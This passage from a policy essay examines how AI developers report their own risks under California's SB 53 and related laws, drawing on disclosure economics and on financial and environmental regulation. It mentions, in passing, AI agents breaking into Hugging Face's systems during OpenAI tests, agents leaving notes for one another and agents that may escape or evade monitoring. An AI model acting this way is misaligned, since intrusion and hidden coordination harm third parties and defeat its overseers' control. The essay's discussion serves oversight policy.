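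The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of another statute. OpenAI's alleged breach of its own policies could also violate SB 53 if those policies are part of a framework it published under that law.

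The attorney general would have had to contradict California's Office of Emergency Services to claim that OpenAI failed to report the breach, because the office had already taken the view that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. General consumer law avoids that conflict and also allows a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalty clause does not.

If the state has relied entirely on older law, SB 53 is weak more because its duties are narrow than because its penalties are small. A larger fine for failing to report would not affect events that companies don't have to report. General law is weak in a different way, because it is usually enforced only after something has gone wrong in public. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, more than two months after the breach. It learned of the 80 incidents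 by asking, and it had a reason to ask only because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Others are taking the same route. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to control their systems and asks the court to intervene. The non-profits couldn't have sued for penalties under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult when most of the alleged danger lies in the future.

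Criminal law seems a poor fit because the main hacking offences require intent, and no person at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out.

### Who can speak up

SB 53 protects some staff from retaliation, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a summary sent to the state omits the worst test result. The protection is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

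The employee may take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't protect a disclosure to a journalist. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove it would have dismissed the person anyway. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

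An earlier version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California Assembly analysis, but a late amendment removed contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53 gives real protection to the people who write risk assessments, who know the most about them, but it leaves a serious gap. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for months in conversations with contractors. The contractors were well placed to notice, but they weren't employees, so SB 53 wouldn't have protected them for reporting it. Evaluators from METR or Apollo who work inside a developer aren't its employees either. An ordinary engineer who finds agents leaving notes for one another may also fall outside SB 53's definition of a protected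 employee. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that is legal.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider group that includes contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the whistleblower duties in Illinois start in January 2027, so staff there will be able to report concerns before audits begin.

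### Can the agencies question what they receive?

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general run the incident reporting system. The final law gives that job to the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the summaries of internal use but can't sue. The law doesn't expressly allow the office to pass those summaries on. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing or inadequate summary, but may have no routine way of finding out about it.

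The office also needs people who can tell a good assessment from a poor one. METR used the equivalent of two and a half staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. If five large developers each sent four summaries a year, and each summary took as much work to check, the office would need about a dozen full-time specialists. Most summaries would take less time, but few people can do this work, and the developers pay them far more than a state can.

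Illinois will face the same problem, with more documents to review. Its emergency agency will receive quarterly summaries, incident reports, disclosure statements and audits, and must build a new regulatory system to handle them, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a briefing from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The yearly audits should reduce how much the agency has to check itself. The public will wait longer for results, because the agency's first yearly report on incidents is due in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

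On paper, New York's new office has wider powers than either state's agency, and the EU's AI Office has the strongest of all.

California may be building expertise in its attorney general's office instead. The Criterion AI's blog post *California AG AI Accountability Unit* reports that Bonta described his office as "beefing up" its in-house knowledge of AI. That would help with lawsuits, but even a well-staffed legal team would need to know what to ask for. The office's experience with OpenAI also suggests that a subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer. It would be more useful to let the Office of Emergency Services demand the assessment behind any summary and share both with the attorney general. Officials could then question a weak report before the developer released the model.

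## What a company gains and loses by reporting its own risks

A penalty of at most $1 million is small for a large AI developer, and the attorney general may never learn that a summary was weak. A developer that reports bad news in full therefore probably has other reasons. Economists have studied those reasons since the early 1980s, mostly with models of sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. The models leave out a lot, but they can be checked by hand and show which conditions lead a company to disclose what it knows.

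### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller can profit by hiding a product's quality. In one example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, they assume exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well give the true number.

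Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stays silent, the price is the average, 0.5. Firms above 0.5 can do better by disclosing, and once they do, the average among the silent firms falls to 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 then disclose too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. For a frontier developer, "quality" would mean how safely it uses its internal models.

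A law against lying would make mandatory AI risk reports unnecessary if Grossman's unravelling result applied, but that result assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, disclosure is free, and someone can check the statement cheaply afterwards. Grossman contrasts a claim that is easy to check, the number of oranges in a box, with one that is hard to check, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anthropic's rating of its misalignment risk as "low" is closer to the doctor's claim. Its statement that a monitor checks a quarter of the potentially consequential steps from common coding tools is closer to the count of oranges, at least for someone who can see the logs.

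Grossman's model also requires buyers to care about what the seller is hiding. Someone who buys a half-empty box of apples bears the loss, but a company that buys a coding assistant loses little if the developer supervises its internal agents badly. The July breach hurt Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests. Customers therefore have little reason to pay less to a developer that doesn't disclose its risks. Investors may care more, since they would pay for a lawsuit, but the pressure to disclose is probably much weaker than in the model.

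When a quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests that the seller offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could similarly promise to compensate anyone whose systems its agents break into. This promise would credibly show that the developer is confident its agents won't commit ordinary intrusions, but it would show much less about catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

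### Showing only the best results

A developer with many results can also choose which ones to include in a risk report. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can leave out some of his data about a product but can't falsify any. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman discloses everything. If the buyer has time for only a few items, the salesman can report the most favourable ones.

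Suppose a developer runs 20 independent safety tests, each with a score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an official has time to read only five. If the developer reports its five best scores, they will average about 0.86, although the average for all 20 is 0.5. In Milgrom's model, the official isn't misled, because the official infers that no unreported score is better than the worst reported one. Here the other 15 would average about 0.38.

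That inference works only if the official knows there were 20 tests. An official who thinks there were five would take 0.86 at face value. A list of every test the developer ran would therefore be useful even without the results, and it would take little time to write. Delaney and colleagues' rule that a developer must explain any missing type of evidence partly serves the same purpose.

### When reporting is expensive

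Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. Verrecchia published a model of this in 1983, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out for students at Stanford. Let *c* be the cost of disclosing and *T* the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. By disclosing, that firm gets *T* − *c*. By staying silent, it gets the average quality of all silent firms, which is *T*/2 when quality is uniform from 0 to 1. Setting the two equal gives

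T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, firms with quality below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.3, that threshold rises to 0.6, and at 0.5 or more no firm discloses. Readers can no longer assume the worst of a silent firm, since it may be fairly good but unwilling to pay.

For AI developers, much of that cost comes from what rivals could learn. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting the evidence behind METR's November assessment. Smith explains that the cost tends to be high when good news for one firm is also good news for its competitors. If a developer reports that an internal model has doubled the pace of its research, rivals learn that the approach works and may spend more on it. Learning that the developer's monitors catch 95% of planted attacks helps them much less. A developer's refusal to publish its detection rates is therefore more suspicious than a refusal to say how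 fast its research is going.

Firms might also oppose reporting even if most of them are safe. In the model, disclosure raises the price for good firms and lowers it for bad ones, but the average price stays at 0.5, so the firms as a group lose the money they spend on disclosing. A firm that doesn't yet know its own quality would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. Society may still benefit overall, because outsiders can use the information.

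California keeps developers' summaries confidential, so rivals never see them and reporting does a developer less harm. But customers and investors don't see them either, so a careful developer can't use its summary to distinguish itself from a careless one. The only reward left is the good opinion of the agency that receives the summary, and the agency has no duty to read it.

### When nobody knows who has tested

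*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether managers have the information, so a firm with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

Suppose that half of all firms have tested themselves, and that an untested firm has no way of proving it. The silent group then consists of every untested firm, with an average quality of 0.5, and the tested firms below *T*, with an average of *T*/2. A tested firm at the threshold must get the same price either way, so *T* equals the average quality of the silent group:

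T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is about 0.41. A firm that has tested itself and scored 0.1 can stay silent, and buyers will value it at 0.41. Untested firms lose from this, because buyers also value them at 0.41 when their true average is 0.5.

A firm can hide a bad result more easily when fewer firms have tested themselves. If 90% of firms are untested, tested firms stay silent when their result is below about 0.49. If only 10% are untested, that threshold falls to about 0.24. A rule that made every developer state which internal models it had assessed would stop tested developers from passing as untested, even if they didn't have to publish the results. Anyone could then ask why a developer that had assessed its strongest model wouldn't say what it found.

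Companies disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith points out that managers often issue unfavourable forecasts, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear that investors will sue them for staying silent. Both motives could apply to Anthropic, which raised its risk rating in August. They are stronger when a company expects to need people's trust for years than when it believes the next few months will decide the AI race.

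### The price of owning up

A developer that reports an incident or a broken promise is often also giving the government evidence against itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a rule-breaker would do this. Let *s* be the full sanction for someone the authorities catch, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *r* the reduced sanction for someone who reports first. A violator who cares only about the expected cost reports if

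r ≤ p × s

If the full penalty is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent costs a company $2 million on average, so it would report if the reduced penalty for reporting were $1.5 million but not if it were $2.5 million. A reduced penalty of $2 million would persuade it to report without making the violation cheaper.

Self-reporting also saves the government money. If 20 firms in 100 break a rule and an agency inspects a fifth of all firms, it makes 20 inspections. If the 20 violators report themselves, the agency needs only 16 inspections to keep the same 20% chance of detection for the other 80. But it can't stop inspecting altogether, because if the chance of detection falls to zero, no violator will accept a penalty for reporting. Kaplow and Shavell show that some inspection is always worthwhile in their basic model.

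The savings are larger when everyone knows about the harm but not who caused it, since one confession ends the search. Hugging Face was in that position between 16 and 21 July. Kaplow and Shavell would reduce the penalty most for a company that confesses when investigators know very little, and less as investigators gather evidence. They also note that early reports can limit the damage from accidents such as toxic spills. An early report can also limit the damage from an agent that is still inside another company's network.

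### Adding the loss of reputation

The basic formula leaves out bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Suppose bad publicity costs a company the same amount whether it reports a violation or the authorities discover it. A company that reports pays this amount for certain, while a silent company pays it only if it gets caught. With a reduced penalty of $1.5 million for reporting, a full penalty of $10 million and a 20% chance of detection, silence has the lower expected cost once the bad publicity costs more than $625,000.

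| Loss of reputation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | Report |
| $0.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.1 million | Report |
| $1 million | $2.5 million | $2.2 million | Stay silent |
| $5 million | $6.5 million | $3.0 million | Stay silent |

A company stops reporting once the loss of reputation from doing so exceeds $625,000. Waiving the reduced penalty for companies that report would raise that limit only to $2.5 million. Beyond that, the government would have to increase the chance of detection or the full penalty.

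People usually judge a cover-up more harshly than a confession, which favours reporting. In the last row, though, reporting is cheaper only if exposure would cost the silent company over $22.5 million in reputation, more than four times the cost of coming forward.

The same method gives a rough idea of how much SB 53's penalties can achieve. Suppose a report carries no penalty of its own and a failure to report costs $1 million if the state finds out. With a 20% chance of discovery, a company that considered only money would report if the damage to its reputation were no more than $250,000. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would raise that limit to $2.5 million. With the present $1 million maximum and a 90% chance of discovery, the limit would be $9 million. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators, who make discovery more likely, may therefore matter more than the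 size of the fine.

Real companies aren't quite this calculating. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, and a lawyer who knowingly helped to hide an incident could lose their career. Kaplow and Shavell also list more ordinary reasons for silence. A violator may underestimate the chance of getting caught, or may not know that it has broken a rule. The second reason seems especially likely with AI agents, since a developer may not notice that an agent has escaped. Kaplow and Shavell found that penalty reductions in practice were often too small to encourage reporting, even where violators had a good chance of avoiding punishment.

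### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The earlier models of silence assume that some firms have tested themselves. But testing is a choice, and a duty to disclose the results can make it less attractive. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without such a duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding the result. If the state enforces a duty to disclose, buyers infer that a silent seller never tested and assume average quality, so the seller can skip testing without arousing suspicion.

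In Dye's setting, when half the firms have tested themselves and disclosure is voluntary, an untested firm gets a price of 0.41. A tested firm gets 0.41 if its result is poor and its true quality if the result is better, which averages 0.59. A test is therefore worth about 0.17 to the firm. If the law makes tested firms disclose everything, they get 0.5 on average and untested firms also get 0.5, so the test is worth nothing and a firm that considered only the price would not pay for one.

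Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied a fuller model in which firms set their own prices and testing costs some firms less than others. Testing is still useful to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that learns its risk can choose a better price, but firms test less than they would under voluntary disclosure. Either system can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and so gives buyers more good news.

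That trade-off favours mandatory disclosure more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary products. Learning that an AI model is safe may let people use it a little sooner, but failing to learn that one is dangerous could lead to deaths. However, the theoretical model omits an argument on the other side because it treats a product's risk as fixed. A developer that finds a fault can often repair it, so testing can prevent harm even if nobody outside hears about it. This is a good reason to protect testing, and it also gives developers some reason to test whatever the law requires.

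Polinsky and Shavell found that the two systems lead to the same result under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, and the firm has its own reason to learn it. Like a warranty, this works only if the firm can pay.

### Summaries of assessments nobody has to make

SB 53 creates the problem that Polinsky and Shavell describe, because developers must summarise assessments that the law doesn't directly require them to make. Suppose a thorough assessment would cost a developer $2 million in staff time and delay, and would save it $5 million on average by finding faults early. If nobody else sees the results, the assessment is worth a net $3 million. But if there is a 30% chance of a serious finding, and reporting it would cost the company $20 million in investigations and lost time, the expected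 cost of disclosure is $6 million and the assessment loses the company $3 million.

In this example, the developer skips the assessment whenever reporting a serious finding would cost it more than $10 million. Reporting such a finding in a California summary probably costs much less than that at present, so developers there likely have little incentive to avoid testing, but only because the reports have so few consequences. New York's office can pass summaries to the attorney general, which makes a bad result more expensive and so makes it more important to require a minimum level of assessment. A legislature that gives its regulator more power over reports should add that requirement at the same time.

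Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could also regulate testing perfectly. In practice, regulators don't know enough to do this. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes but not how toxic the smoke is.

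A duty to run particular AI tests would leave similar gaps, which is another reason for a minimum standard that lets developers choose their methods. But a developer could meet a vague duty with a cheap test that was unlikely to find anything, so it should also have to explain what its methods could have missed. The state would also need a way to find out what a developer knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, at least sometimes, because it can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. In California, only the attorney general clearly has such powers.

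### Who reported to the Environmental Protection Agency

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a bargain like Kaplow and Shavell's. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid much or all of the punitive part of the fine. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the programme in several papers.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008) compared data on which facilities had used the policy with the facilities' enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the formula, since recent enforcement makes detection seem more likely and immunity reduces the expected penalty for reporting. The programme was voluntary, but much of the facilities'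 willingness to use it seems to have come from the regulator's presence.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that voluntarily reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. However, managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more likely to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement.

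*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators monitored them heavily, and less likely when they had poor compliance records. An agency that relaxed inspections for every company that reported would therefore sometimes reward companies that don't keep their promises.

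Environmental inspectors can measure a plant's emissions on site, and they usually have a legal limit to compare them with. California has no comparable inspections of internal AI use and no fixed limit on the risk, so its developers face much less of the pressure that accompanied self-reporting to the EPA. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are the nearest equivalent to inspectors, but they need the companies' permission to be there. To copy the EPA's approach, a state would first have to create inspections, then offer lower penalties to developers that reported before an inspector arrived.

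## How disclosure works in finance

Financial regulators also make companies report on themselves, and they can usually send inspectors. They have accounting standards and long records of losses, and they can impose much larger fines than any American AI law allows. Where self-reporting fails in finance despite these advantages, it is unlikely to work better for AI.

| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | Who checks it | Typical failure |
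|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public company reporting | Companies that sell shares to the public | Investors and the market regulator | Executives and outside auditors | Weaknesses come out after the damage |
| Self-assessment of risk | Banks and insurers | Their supervisors, in confidence | The supervisors | Estimates are too low where that saves money |
| Suspicious activity reports | Banks, casinos and other financial businesses | The US Treasury and law enforcement, in confidence | Examiners | There are too many reports to read |
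| Bank supervision | Banks, which must open their records | Examiners | The examiners themselves | Examiners see a problem and act too late |

### Public company reporting

An American company that sells shares to the public must disclose various kinds of "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company first decides for itself what is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reviews a selection of filings and can sue over misleading ones. Because the test is about investors, a danger to other people counts as material only if it could also matter to shareholders.

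Since 2005, annual reports have had to include a section on "risk factors". Lawyers tend to make these sections long and general, because a warning helps defend the company if investors later sue. They are still worth reading. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies disclosed more risk factors, and that companies wrote more about the kinds of risk they actually faced. It also found that share prices reflected the information. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that investors reacted more strongly when companies gave specifics such as names, places and figures.

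Companies sometimes describe a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In October 2024, the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyberattacks this way. Unisys had known of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. AI risk reports could mislead in the same way, and a rule against it would be easy to write. A developer that says its agents "could" evade monitoring should have to say whether any have done so.

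Under a rule the SEC adopted in July 2023, a company must publicly describe a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. The US attorney general can postpone publication to protect national security or public safety. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule, arguing that early publication interferes with the response and helps extortionists. The argument about extortion had some support, because in November 2023 a ransomware gang had reported one of its own victims to the SEC for not disclosing an attack.

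That objection is much weaker for AI incident reports, because they go to a state agency in confidence. The words "without unreasonable delay" would be worth copying into California's law, because developers could stall in the same way under its 15-day deadline.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, goes further by making companies report on their own controls. Section 302, which took effect in August 2002 (Ge and McVay, 2005), requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Under section 404, management must also assess the company's controls over its accounts every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. Management can't call the controls effective if it has found a "material weakness", which the 2004 auditing standard defined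 as a flaw that leaves more than a remote likelihood of a material error in the accounts.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether internal control reports give any warning by studying companies that later corrected their published accounts and had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The others and their auditors had called the controls effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over the years.

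An invented example shows what this does to the value of a clean report. Suppose that 10% of companies have a serious weakness, and that 32.4% of those report it. The chance that a company with a clean report has a weakness is then

(0.1 × 0.676) / (0.1 × 0.676 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

An investor who started at 10% has learned very little. The real system may do better, because a company that reports a weakness and fixes it in time may never need to correct its accounts, so it would not appear in the study. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that never restated their accounts.

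Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor a lot for other services. Most leading AI developers are large and need a lot of capital. Companies were more likely to report if they had recently changed their auditor or management, perhaps because newcomers had no past opinion to defend.

A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. The American Accounting Association, which published the study, said the study found no evidence that anyone enforced section 404, even where a company had probably misstated its accounts on purpose. Companies that had admitted to weak controls were more likely to face penalties. One plausible reason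 is that an executive who has reported a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it.

An AI law that copied these rules would need to avoid punishing candour. A regulator could investigate when a report of no problems later proves wrong, and be more lenient with developers that had already admitted a problem.

Personal certification could easily carry over to AI. A developer's chief executive could sign a statement that the risk report mentions every serious incident and every relevant test the company knows of. Whether that statement is true is a question of fact, so the executive would not have to vouch for a disputed scientific judgement. The auditor's opinion is much harder to copy. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards and can lose their licences, while nobody licenses people to judge whether a model is misaligned. Even the study of Sarbanes-Oxley depended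 on accounting standards, under which a corrected account proves that the earlier one was wrong. An AI developer can be wrong about a risk for years without anything happening to prove it.

### Banks' and insurers' assessments of their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In an internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), the bank works out how much capital it needs, including for risks that standard formulas leave out. The bank's supervisor reviews the assessment and can require the bank to hold more capital.

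Insurers carry out a similar exercise, the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). In the United States, larger insurers send a confidential summary to a state regulator each year. The chief risk officer, or another responsible executive, signs the summary to confirm that the company uses the process described in it and has given the board a copy. EU rules also require a new assessment without delay when an insurer's risks change significantly.

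These are the closest financial equivalents of the internal-use summaries that AI developers send to California. The signature and the duty to reassess after a change would suit AI well, and neither needs data on past disasters. But a financial supervisor that distrusts a summary can ask for the work behind it and make the company hold more capital. California's emergency office has no express power to do anything similar.

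Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to help set their capital requirements. The most important input was the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A higher estimate meant that the bank needed more capital for the loan, so estimating risk honestly could cost the bank money.

A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors approved each model only after examining it. The bank then had to validate the model every year. Approval took time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital requirements for some of its loans but not for others.

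Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap as a natural experiment. Their data covered 1,603 German banks, 45 of which had chosen to use their own models. The table compares the two groups of loans at those 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
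| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults in every year for the loans where a low estimate reduced their capital requirement, but not for the others. The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the requirement for these loans.

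The banks seem to have known more than they reported, since they charged higher interest rates on the loans that their models rated as safer. The gap was also wider at banks that were short of capital, and where the rules gave a bank more discretion. But Behn and colleagues don't think this was fraud. Banks did not lower their existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system. The problem was worst for loans they made afterwards, so the incentive seems to have made the models less accurate on new loans, which can happen without anyone deciding to lie.

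Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States without waiting for loans to default. American regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share, so Plosser and Santos could compare what fifteen banks reported about the same loans at the same time, using the median estimate as a benchmark.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, estimates of the probability of default differed by up to one percentage point, in data where the median estimate was 0.7%. That was enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a tendency toward optimism. Weak banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on their loans, which optimism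 alone would not account for.

Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from a favourable estimate. Under an EU rule that began to apply in 2025, the risk a bank measures with its own models cannot fall below a set percentage of the standard formula's result. This floor rises from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

An AI law could set a floor too, by requiring certain safeguards for every internal agent with access to training code, however low the developer rates the risk. It could also copy the comparison between banks. Developers seldom assess the same system, but a regulator could ask them all to assess the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download), each using its own methods. A developer that rated the risk far lower than the others did would have to explain the difference. Britain's former financial regulator ran a similar exercise with a hypothetical set of loans.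 Plosser and Santos warn, though, that banks that expect a comparison may report what they think the others will say. Developers would therefore have to submit their answers before seeing anyone else's.

Loss data is harder to replace. Behn and colleagues had more than 50,000 lending relationships of the affected kind in 2008 alone, so over a thousand defaults a year showed which estimates were wrong. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%, compared with 99% if the developer were right. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely favour one estimate over the other.

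However, smaller failures happen often enough to test predictions about them. A developer could predict how many times its agents will exceed their permissions in the next quarter, or what share of planted attacks its monitors will catch, and regulators could then compare the predictions with the results. A developer whose predictions were repeatedly wrong would deserve less trust when it called the risk of catastrophe "low", although a good record on small failures would not prove that the risk was low.

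### Suspicious activity reports

American banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when a customer may be committing a crime. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose.

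The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after first detecting the facts that call for one, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. For an urgent matter, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone the police or another suitable authority immediately. It must keep the supporting records for five years and hand them over to investigators and examiners on request.

Neither the bank nor the government may tell the customer that a report exists. The law also protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making the report. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may still discuss the underlying transactions with customers, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains.

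FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Penalties probably contribute to this volume, since FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal year 2025 and banks are not fined for reporting too much. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how excessive fines can make banks report so many harmless transactions that the government learns less. An investigator at the US tax agency, quoted in Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity*, similarly said that treating everything as important makes it impossible to tell what matters.

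It is hard to tell how bad the problem is. Tax investigators found at least one report of some kind on the main subject in FinCEN's database in 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, but only about 10% of their investigations began with a suspicious activity report. The reports seem to help much more with investigating known suspects than with finding new ones. FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of users found its data valuable, though it admits that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. Anthony (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, complains that FinCEN has not published the full data needed to evaluate the system.

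More pressure on banks does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can assess a bank's judgement as well as how many reports it files, which may explain why inspections work better than the threat of a fine.

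American regulators have been trying to reduce the burden on banks. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, confirmed that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a report, or record why it decided not to file one. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules, which would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures. Congress had already asked in 2020 for companies that file reports to get more feedback on what investigators find useful.

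The most valuable feature of bank reporting rules for AI is the "reason to suspect" standard. A bank must report a suspected crime without having to establish that it took place, whereas the state AI laws require a report only after actual harm or a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in late May 2026. Under the banks' standard and 30-day deadline, the company would have had to report them by the end of June, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

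The volume of reports would be less of a problem with AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 businesses. If five developers each sent one report every day, an agency would receive 1,825 a year, fewer than FinCEN gets in four hours. Each report would take longer to read, but with so few companies, the agency could phone a developer to say which reports were useful. It could also require a short note whenever a developer decided not to report a borderline event, a record that banks no longer need to keep.

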